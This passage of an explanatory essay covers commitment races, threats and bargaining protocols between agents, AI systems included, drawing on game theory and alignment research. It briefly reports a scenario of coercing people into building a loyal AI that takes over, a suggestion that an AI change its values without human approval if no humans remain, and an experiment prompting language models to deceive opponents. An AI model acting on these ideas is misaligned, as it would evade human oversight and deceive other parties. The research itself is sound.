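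In a later comment, Kokotajlo argued that the incentive to commit depends on what the other agents are like. The temptation to bully them is very strong if most are best responders, but the incentive "goes in the opposite direction" if many have defences against exploitation. Bullies then waste resources and get into nasty fights, and the others might gang up on them first.

The break-even figures support him, especially where the stakes are high. One resister in 12 is enough to make committing unprofitable when c is −10, while half the population has to resist when the crash is milder. Retaliation by others makes committing even less attractive. If it reduced the first mover's payoff by 1, committing would be profitable only if more than 75% of drivers yielded when c is 0, and about 99% when c is −10.

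But these figures don't explain why anyone would become a resister. Suppose that c is −10 and that 5% of drivers never yield. First movers know this percentage but can't tell who the resisters are. Since the other 95% yield, first movers commit. A resister who meets a committed first mover gets −10, while a driver who yields gets 1. If the proportion of resisters rises above one in 12, first movers stop committing, but the resisters then do no better than the drivers who would have yielded. So drivers have no reason to join a small group of hidden resisters.

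A visible resister benefits from resisting straight away. A first mover who recognises a resister doesn't commit, so the resister gets about 2.83 from the ordinary game instead of the 1 it would get by yielding. Parfit's assumption that everyone is transparent matters most here, because the first mover has to recognise the resister before deciding whether to commit. Being able to read each other's code makes threats between AI systems more credible, but this result suggests it could also make those systems harder to threaten.

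DiGiovanni draws the same distinction when he asks which agents will do well. An agent can benefit if others see how it behaves and treat it better as a result. It doesn't follow that a fair commitment will help an agent if others can't see it before they make their own.

Even visible resistance deters only first movers that are still free to respond to it. Suppose that a fraction q of first movers have already committed, while the rest look at B's policy and commit only if they gain by it. If B always yields, they all commit, and B gets 1. If B never yields, the free ones don't commit, and B gets 2 or 2.83 from the ordinary game with them, but it crashes into all the others. Under the randomised policy in the table below, B refuses just often enough to deter the free first movers, that is, slightly more than half the time when c is 0, or one time in 12 when c is −10.

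| B does better than by always yielding if | c = 0 | c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| B never yields | q is below 1/2 | q is below 1/7 |
| B refuses just often enough to deter | q is below about 2/3 | q is below about 2/3 |

The main advantage of refusing only some of the time is that resistance can be worthwhile even when many opponents can't respond to it. If a crash would be disastrous, never yielding is worthwhile only when more than six in seven first movers are free to respond, whereas the randomised policy requires only about one in three. The second threshold is the same for any crash payoff below 1, because B can refuse less often when the crash is worse.

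Agents can still hold different beliefs about the same population. A first mover might believe that 95% of drivers will yield, while a resister believes that 90% of first movers can still adapt. When c is −10, the first mover expects to gain by committing, and the resister expects to do better by never yielding than by always yielding. If the two meet, neither yields and they crash. Better evidence about the population would help both, but each may commit before getting it.

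### How people treat low offers

According to *Ultimatum Game*, people offered a share of $10 almost always accept half, but the lower the offer, the more often they reject it. About 85% of proposers offer at least $4.

In the results the page describes, a proposer's average earnings fall by very roughly 80 cents for every dollar taken off the offer, although people are more forgiving of offers of $4. If earnings fell by the same amount with each dollar, a proposer who offered $3 would earn $3.40 on average, so people would accept about half the time. They would accept $1 about one time in five. Someone following Yudkowsky's rule would accept these offers 71% and 56% of the time. People therefore make greed far less profitable than the rule would, and they give up more money to do so.

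The page suggests that this harshness may make sense when some people accept low offers more readily than others. Suppose most people accept an offer of $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, slightly less than from offering $5. If a few "doves" accept it 90% of the time, the proposer expects $6.30 from each of them. Offering $3 to a stranger becomes more profitable than offering $5 once more than one person in 14 is a dove, and the others would then have to refuse more often to restore the balance. If more than five people in seven always accepted $3, offering it would be more profitable even if everyone else always refused.

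People do seem to care whether a refusal could have led to a better offer. The page cites an experiment published by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in 2003, in which people were much more likely to accept $2 if they knew the proposer couldn't have offered more. Dislike of unequal outcomes alone doesn't explain this, since the money is divided the same way in both cases. The result fits the idea that people refuse in order to influence offers, but it fits equally well if people are angry only at proposers who choose to be mean.

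People who think more carefully are somewhat closer to being best responders. Calvillo and Burgeno (*Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, 2015) gave 184 participants an unfair offer and a test of how readily they question their intuitive answers. The more reflective participants were more likely to accept. In the Arbital page's results, even high scorers on a test of this kind refused often enough to make low offers unprofitable. Proposers facing them lost around 67 cents for each dollar they took off the offer, compared with 80 cents when facing people in general.

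Human opponents sometimes yield to a first mover and sometimes resist. In Huck and Müller's experiment with envelopes, followers nearly always gave way when they saw the signal for a commitment. Giving way meant adjusting to a rival's move, and refusing would usually have reduced their own payoff. By contrast, many of Poulsen's proposers refused a responder's committed demand for most of the money. People seem to yield more readily when they see the other side's move as a fact to work around than when they see it as an attempt to take their share.

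None of these experiments involved a disaster. A student who refuses $2 loses $2, while a driver who refuses to swerve loses 11 times as much when c is −10 as when c is 0. People who reject a low offer when a few dollars are at stake might well give way to a similar demand if their lives depended on it.

### A reputation for refusing

Someone who expects to bargain again has another reason to refuse, because later opponents may hear about it. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer of $1 costs the responder only $1. If the next proposer hears about the refusal and offers $5 instead, the responder gains $4, which more than covers the loss. But rejecting $4 costs $4, and if later proposers then offer $5, the responder gains only $1 per game and needs four more games to break even. A reputation for refusing therefore protects people better against very greedy demands than against slightly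 greedy ones.

An agent can also become known more easily for always refusing than for refusing occasionally. If B accepts an offer of $4 five times in six, the next proposer may see an acceptance and conclude that B gives in easily. After 16 such offers, there is still about a 5% chance that B has never refused one. In Chicken, when c is −10, B needs to refuse to give way to a committed driver only about one time in 12, so it would take 35 encounters for the chance that B has no refusals on record to fall below 5%. Each of those refusals would mean a crash, and few agents would survive many crashes.

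If B is an AI system that can show others its code, it may not need a track record. Opponents can read its refusal probability directly from the code, as long as they have reason to believe that B will run that code. They also need to trust the random draw that decides whether B refuses. Once an opponent has committed, B would prefer a draw that lets it yield, so it has a motive to cheat. Using a random number from a source that B doesn't control and both sides can check would remove this temptation.

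Kokotajlo doubts that AI systems can rely on reputation. Apart from the problem of very high stakes, a system might not believe that it lives among powerful agents who would exploit any sign of weakness. A system that expected only one important bargain would have no later opponents to impress.

Making threats can be a bad strategy even when many targets would yield, if someone else punishes the threateners. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay a ransom to free someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. This requires an authority strong enough to punish threateners, and there might not be one when the most powerful agents confront each other.

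Kokotajlo is also fairly hopeful about the agents themselves. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a pure best responder, and he thinks realistic agents won't start out that way unless someone deliberately designs them to. People have inherited defences against exploitation from evolution and culture, and an AI system might acquire some of them through learning. He suggests that AI systems could also study how past societies handled oaths and disagreements about fairness.

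Wei Dai was less reassured, because humans often give in to threats, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may do no better. Future threats may also look very different from those human instincts evolved to handle. Today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, and must spend effort preventing rebellion. Dai suggested that a future threatener could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over. Kokotajlo agreed that systems which simply deferred to humans would be about as good at resisting threats as those humans. He said that much of his worry about really nasty conflicts comes from the possibility of such systems, and perhaps even more from the possibility that people will build pure best responders, intentionally or not.

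## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A driver who throws away the steering wheel beats anyone who can still swerve and crashes into anyone who has done the same. A conditional commitment would let the driver treat these two kinds of opponent differently. The driver could visibly hand the car to an autopilot that swerves if the other driver has committed to sharing the road and otherwise drives straight. Two drivers with this autopilot would both swerve and get 3 each, an outcome that isn't an equilibrium in the ordinary game.

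### Programs that read each other

Suppose each driver submits a computer program that will steer the car, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the theory of such games in 2004. Here is a short program for Chicken:

1. Read the other driver's program.
2. If it is identical to this one, swerve.
3. Otherwise, drive straight.

If both drivers submit this program, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program drives straight and B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither gains by changing programs, and the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. The drivers can submit their programs at the same time, so neither has to go first.

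Sharing is harder when the two sides can't both have a good outcome at once. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which each player can fight for a prize or relinquish it. A player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both relinquish, they get nothing. Taking turns would be fair, but they play only once. If the players chose at random, independently of each other, the best they could do would be for each to fight with probability 5/8. Each would then get only about 3.1 on average, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does.

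A lottery that both sides control solves this. Each player adds a digit, 0 or 1, to their program. If the programs are otherwise identical, A fights when the digits match and B fights when they differ. Either player can guarantee even odds by picking their digit at random, so neither can rig the result. Each player's expected payoff is now 5. Schelling's two dynamite trucks would need a similar lottery, since neither gets through if both back up.

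Programs that compare texts are fragile, because one extra space in B's program would make A's drive straight. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so two programs that act alike get the same treatment.

Two programs that each began by simulating the other in full would never finish. One remedy is for each program to swerve 5% of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise to copy what the other program does against it. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, always with a swerve, so two such programs both swerve. A program that always drives straight would beat one of them 5% of the time and crash the other 95%.

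### What the commitment folk theorem proves

For every game in which two players each have a finite list of options, Kalai and colleagues constructed a set of devices for making commitments of this kind. One can think of the devices as programs or as agents with instructions. The equilibria of the game with these devices include every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the other could hold them down to. The earlier folk theorem for repeated games gives the same range of outcomes, but here the players meet only once.

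The commitments are voluntary. Either player can decline to use a device and play the ordinary game, and the other player's device can't detect which move they have chosen.

In Chicken, the worst a driver can do to the other is drive straight, which limits the other's payoff to at most 1. The theorem therefore covers any achievable outcome that gives each driver at least 1.

| What the two programs do when they meet | A's payoff | B's payoff |
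|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3 | 3 |
| Hold a lottery over who swerves | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A drives straight and B swerves | 4 | 1 |
| Half the time both swerve, half the time only B does | 3.5 | 2 |
| Crash two times in three, otherwise both swerve (c = 0) | 1 | 1 |

Even the last row is an equilibrium if each program drives straight against anything except its partner.

Conditional commitments need careful wording because two of them can be impossible to satisfy together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No two prices can satisfy both advertisements. They avoid this problem by letting a commitment depend on the text of the other side's commitment, not on the resulting action. If each shop undercuts the price posted in the other's advertisement, both sell at $450.

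The theorem shows that two drivers who can make conditional commitments needn't crash, but it doesn't determine which row of the table they should choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal before they can settle on one outcome. If each driver expects to win the ordinary game, both will think a fair lottery leaves them worse off.

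Suppose A submits a program that accepts only terms that give each driver 3, and B submits one that accepts only the mixture that gives B 3.5 and A 2. Each program drives straight against any program with different terms, so the drivers crash, even though either set of terms would have given both of them more than 1.

### A race over the conditions

B could try to avoid this crash by adding an exception that makes its program swerve if A's terms clash with its own. But if A expects that, A will write a program that insists on 4.

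The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the same reason for doubting this fix in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems might each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done so. Each could have promised to drop its demand if it discovered that the two demands clashed. But each may reason that an opponent who knows about the promise will demand more, and so decide not to make it. The side that commits first, and without exceptions, still has the advantage.

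Several readers of Kokotajlo's post on commitment races hoped that putting better conditions on commitments would end the race. One suggested that an agent could commit to act on whatever it knows later. When it met a bargaining partner, the two would agree on a shared picture of the world and then apply a standard bargaining solution, such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky. The agent could keep learning until then, because its commitment would already allow for what it learned.

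The reader accepted that the agents would still have to agree on which solutions were acceptable. Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable, but asked how an agent bound by it would treat a partner who was otherwise cooperative but didn't want to agree on a picture of the world. He was also "still feeling burned" by commitments that had seemed good but turned out to be dangerous. The reader then proposed an escape clause that would let the agent depart from the procedure if the partner gave reasons that persuaded a trusted part of the agent, built to weigh arguments. Kokotajlo liked this, provided that this part reasoned about general principles and not about which choice would get the best outcome, since otherwise others could bully it like any best responder.

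Another reader argued that an agent can protect itself against its ignorance by adding "unless I find an agent with commitment X" to its commitment, even if it hasn't yet thought of X. Kokotajlo replied that working out the right exceptions still takes time. While thinking about them, an agent may realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it does. A best responder will then write an exception for that opponent, which amounts to giving in.

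A flexible condition could have settled the earlier dispute over the shared computer. System A wants 8 of the 12 hours and system B wants 6, each based on a reasonable theory of fairness. If both had committed to accept either theory and toss a coin between them, A would expect 7 hours and B 5, without conflict. But a commitment to accept *any* theory of fairness would invite A to invent one that gives it 11 hours. So the agents need either a list of acceptable theories, which each would like to write, or a judge to decide which theories are acceptable.

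The other side can also penalize taking time to think. A third reader wanted an agent to punish bullying but still be able to admit that it had overlooked something. The same reader then noticed that a used-car dealer could make an offer that ends if the buyer takes more than a moment to consider it. The buyer would have to rely on whatever it had worked out beforehand.

My own reading of this exchange would be too generous to either side if it treated the dispute as all or nothing.

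 Conditions deal well with facts that an agent hasn't learned yet, and much less well with opponents who choose their own terms in response.

### A delay before commitments bind

Some clashes happen only because news travels too slowly, as when the house buyer's and seller's letters crossed. A protocol called Boomerang aims to undo these. It needs a shared registry, such as a blockchain network or an international body, that records when each commitment arrives. The main rules are:

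- A commitment binds only after a fixed delay, say one minute, and its owner can revoke it until then.
- Before the delay ends, the owner sends the registry a sealed decision to keep or revoke the commitment, and unseals it afterwards.
- Only the side whose commitment binds later can make its decision depend on the other side's.

In the protocol's version of Chicken, Alice and Bob are driving toward each other and will meet in three minutes. A crash is worth −100 to each driver, winning is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20 because the car ends up in a shrubbery.

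| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to driving straight |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same |
| 0:53 | Bob seals his decision: "If Alice keeps her commitment, I revoke mine" |
| 0:55 | Alice seals hers: "I keep my commitment" |
| 1:01 and 1:02 | The two deadlines pass |
| 1:04 and 1:07 | Bob and then Alice unseal their decisions |

Alice drives straight and Bob swerves. With ordinary steering wheels, they would have crashed.

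Sealing the decisions prevents a second race. If Bob could prove early that he would keep his commitment, he might frighten Alice into revoking hers. The rules therefore let anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel that commitment, so Bob would be foolish to show Alice his. He could still keep his commitment and hope that she revokes hers, but she has no reason to, because she expects him to use his exception.

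A fourth rule lets the drivers improve on a hasty result. At 0:37, Bob realises that they could both stop, and that he could publicly declare Alice the tougher driver and pay her 1. This would give her 11 instead of 10, and him −1 instead of −20. Alice won't revoke her commitment on trust, so Bob makes a new commitment to the plan and lets her make her decision depend on it. She may refuse, and might keep refusing to get a better offer, which brings back some risk of running out of time.

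A critic objected that Bob could always have swerved, and that Alice would keep her commitment. If the delay threatened her lead, the critic said, she would commit somewhere else, by a method she couldn't revoke. A defender replied that Alice is supposed to keep her commitment, and that the delay is meant for Bob, who committed only because he hadn't heard about hers and now wants to back out.

The reply is right about crossed commitments, but the race to be first remains. Assume the usual payoffs and that each driver is equally likely to reach the registry first. If the other driver commits, committing yields 2.5 on average and waiting yields 1. If the other driver waits, committing yields 4 and waiting yields 2 or 2.83. Committing is better in either case, so both drivers commit immediately.

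| Expected payoff to each driver | c = 0 | c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can commit | 2 | about 2.83 |
| Ordinary commitments that can cross | 1.33 | about 2.66 |
| Boomerang | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Boomerang, with payments between drivers | 3 | 3 |

Boomerang removes the crashes in both columns. But when c is −10, the drivers rarely crashed without it and usually both swerved, so the protocol leaves them slightly worse off unless they can also pay each other. With payments, the second driver can offer the first a little more than 1 to swerve too, and still gain.

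The critic's point about committing elsewhere is harder to answer. The protocol's designer considers adoption the biggest challenge and suggests that agents might penalise anyone who commits outside the registry. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable proxy to seal it, which would make the decision credible before the deadline without revealing the sealed copy.

### Improvements that don't settle who wins

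Boomerang works by favouring whoever commits first. Another approach tries to make every possible result less bad without settling who wins. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* does this however the bargaining would have gone, so the two sides can accept it even if they disagree about who would have won.

Making a crash milder isn't enough, because players may then risk it more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate a better method with a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, to concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede on its own, since swerving always gives it a higher payoff, but conceding produces a large total payoff for the two to share.

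Before playing, the drivers agree to write "firm" or "yield" on slips of paper and to act on the combination. If player 1 writes "firm" and player 2 writes "yield", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays back 3. The other combinations with a "yield" work the same way, with larger payments. If both write "firm", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash; otherwise, both swerve.

| | Original game | New game |
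|---|---|---|
| Both firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 firm, player 2 yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 yields, player 2 firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. The gaps between payoffs all shrink by half, so a driver who had reason to hold firm before still does. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver holds firm one time in six in both games, but the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. If player 1 would have won anyway, player 1 still gets 5, and player 2 gets 3 instead of 1.

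Suppose the drivers had changed only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2. In the mixed equilibrium they would then hold firm two times in five, and their average payoff would *fall* to 2.2.

The method assumes that the drivers will play the new game as they would have played the old one. This is plausible when the two games have the same structure, but nothing forces the drivers to do so. The method also works only if there is a gain to share that the players would otherwise miss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

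The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two forms that might suit AI systems. One is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose B might threaten to burn down A's warehouse. A can adopt a policy of giving in to threats against a cheap statue exactly as often as to threats against the warehouse. If the statue is also a little easier to destroy, B will threaten the statue instead. B gets its way as often as before, but if A refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses only the statue.

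The other form is a *renegotiation program*. It bargains as its owner originally intended, but if the bargaining fails and the other side has a similar program, both propose a less destructive outcome and take it if their proposals match. The Center imagines two AI systems that demand 50% and 80% of the say over a successor's values. By default, one of them sets off a doomsday device when these demands clash. If both have renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but neither sets off the device.

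*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies such programs for agents that hold definite beliefs about each other. According to the Center's summary, under certain conditions each agent prefers to take part and does at least as well as if it had fully conceded to the others. For the two systems sharing a computer, that would mean at least 6 hours for A and 4 for B instead of a war.

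### Shutting out the improvements by accident

Even an agreement that helps everyone can fail without the right incentives. The Center compares one danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent that expects a failed bargain to do less harm may demand more. Its opponents will foresee this and join the agreement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. The sides may also prefer different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over.

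A surrogate goal arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. If A already cares about the statue when it decides how much to demand, it has something to lose by demanding too much. If A sets its demands first and leaves a successor to care about the statue, A can make reckless demands at the successor's expense, and B may refuse to cooperate.

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but it isn't nearly certain, because people or AI systems might rule them out by mistake. Its example is a developer who, for good safety reasons, forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the system could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could have let the system adopt one without approval if no humans were left.

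The Center plans to test current models for reasoning that would prevent such improvements, and to work out which early choices are dangerous and explain them to AI companies. It is also preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants, though it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. It warns that its advice could backfire if developers became so cautious that they delayed helpful commitments. An agent can therefore lose these improvements if it commits to something else too early or waits too long to commit to them.

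### Agents that learn to make commitments

Researchers have started to test whether artificial agents can use conditional commitments. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by trial and error in three-stage games. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the plan binds them. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely.

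In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it nearly every time. Without a joint commitment, they almost never cooperated. Agents trained independently without commitments ended up betraying each other, and so did agents that could offer each other payments under a contract.

In a second game, no single step could benefit both agents. One agent could gain 2 points only if the other lost 1, and otherwise both got nothing. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained an average of half a point per step. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups of two to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. Their training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting alone.

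A plan bound nobody until everyone accepted it, so these agents never faced a commitment race. An agent that met a partner who always proposed betrayal could decline and protect itself. The results are good evidence that self-interested agents can learn to use a fair commitment device, but they don't show whether such agents would choose it if they could also commit unilaterally.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, came closer to Tennenholtz's setting by having language models read and write programs. They first gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled almost every meaningful word in the code. Models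 did significantly worse on programs that involved chance, which matters for bargaining because fair lotteries and occasional refusals both rely on it. Later models may well read code better.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten runs of ten rounds. Within a run, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one.

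The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Programs that inspected the opponent's code while running were most common in the first round. After that, the agents mostly studied their opponents' code between rounds and wrote simpler programs that responded to the opponent's moves, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. As in the folk theorem, agents could cooperate because they could read each other's programs, but they did not always do so.

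Agents may not need matching code to recognise a fair partner. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies. An agent could then recognise a fair partner whose program looks nothing like its own, though it would sometimes misread one. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, a misreading did little harm because the agents could rewrite their programs after every round. A driver whose program mistakes a fair partner for a bully may crash and have no later round in which to correct the program.
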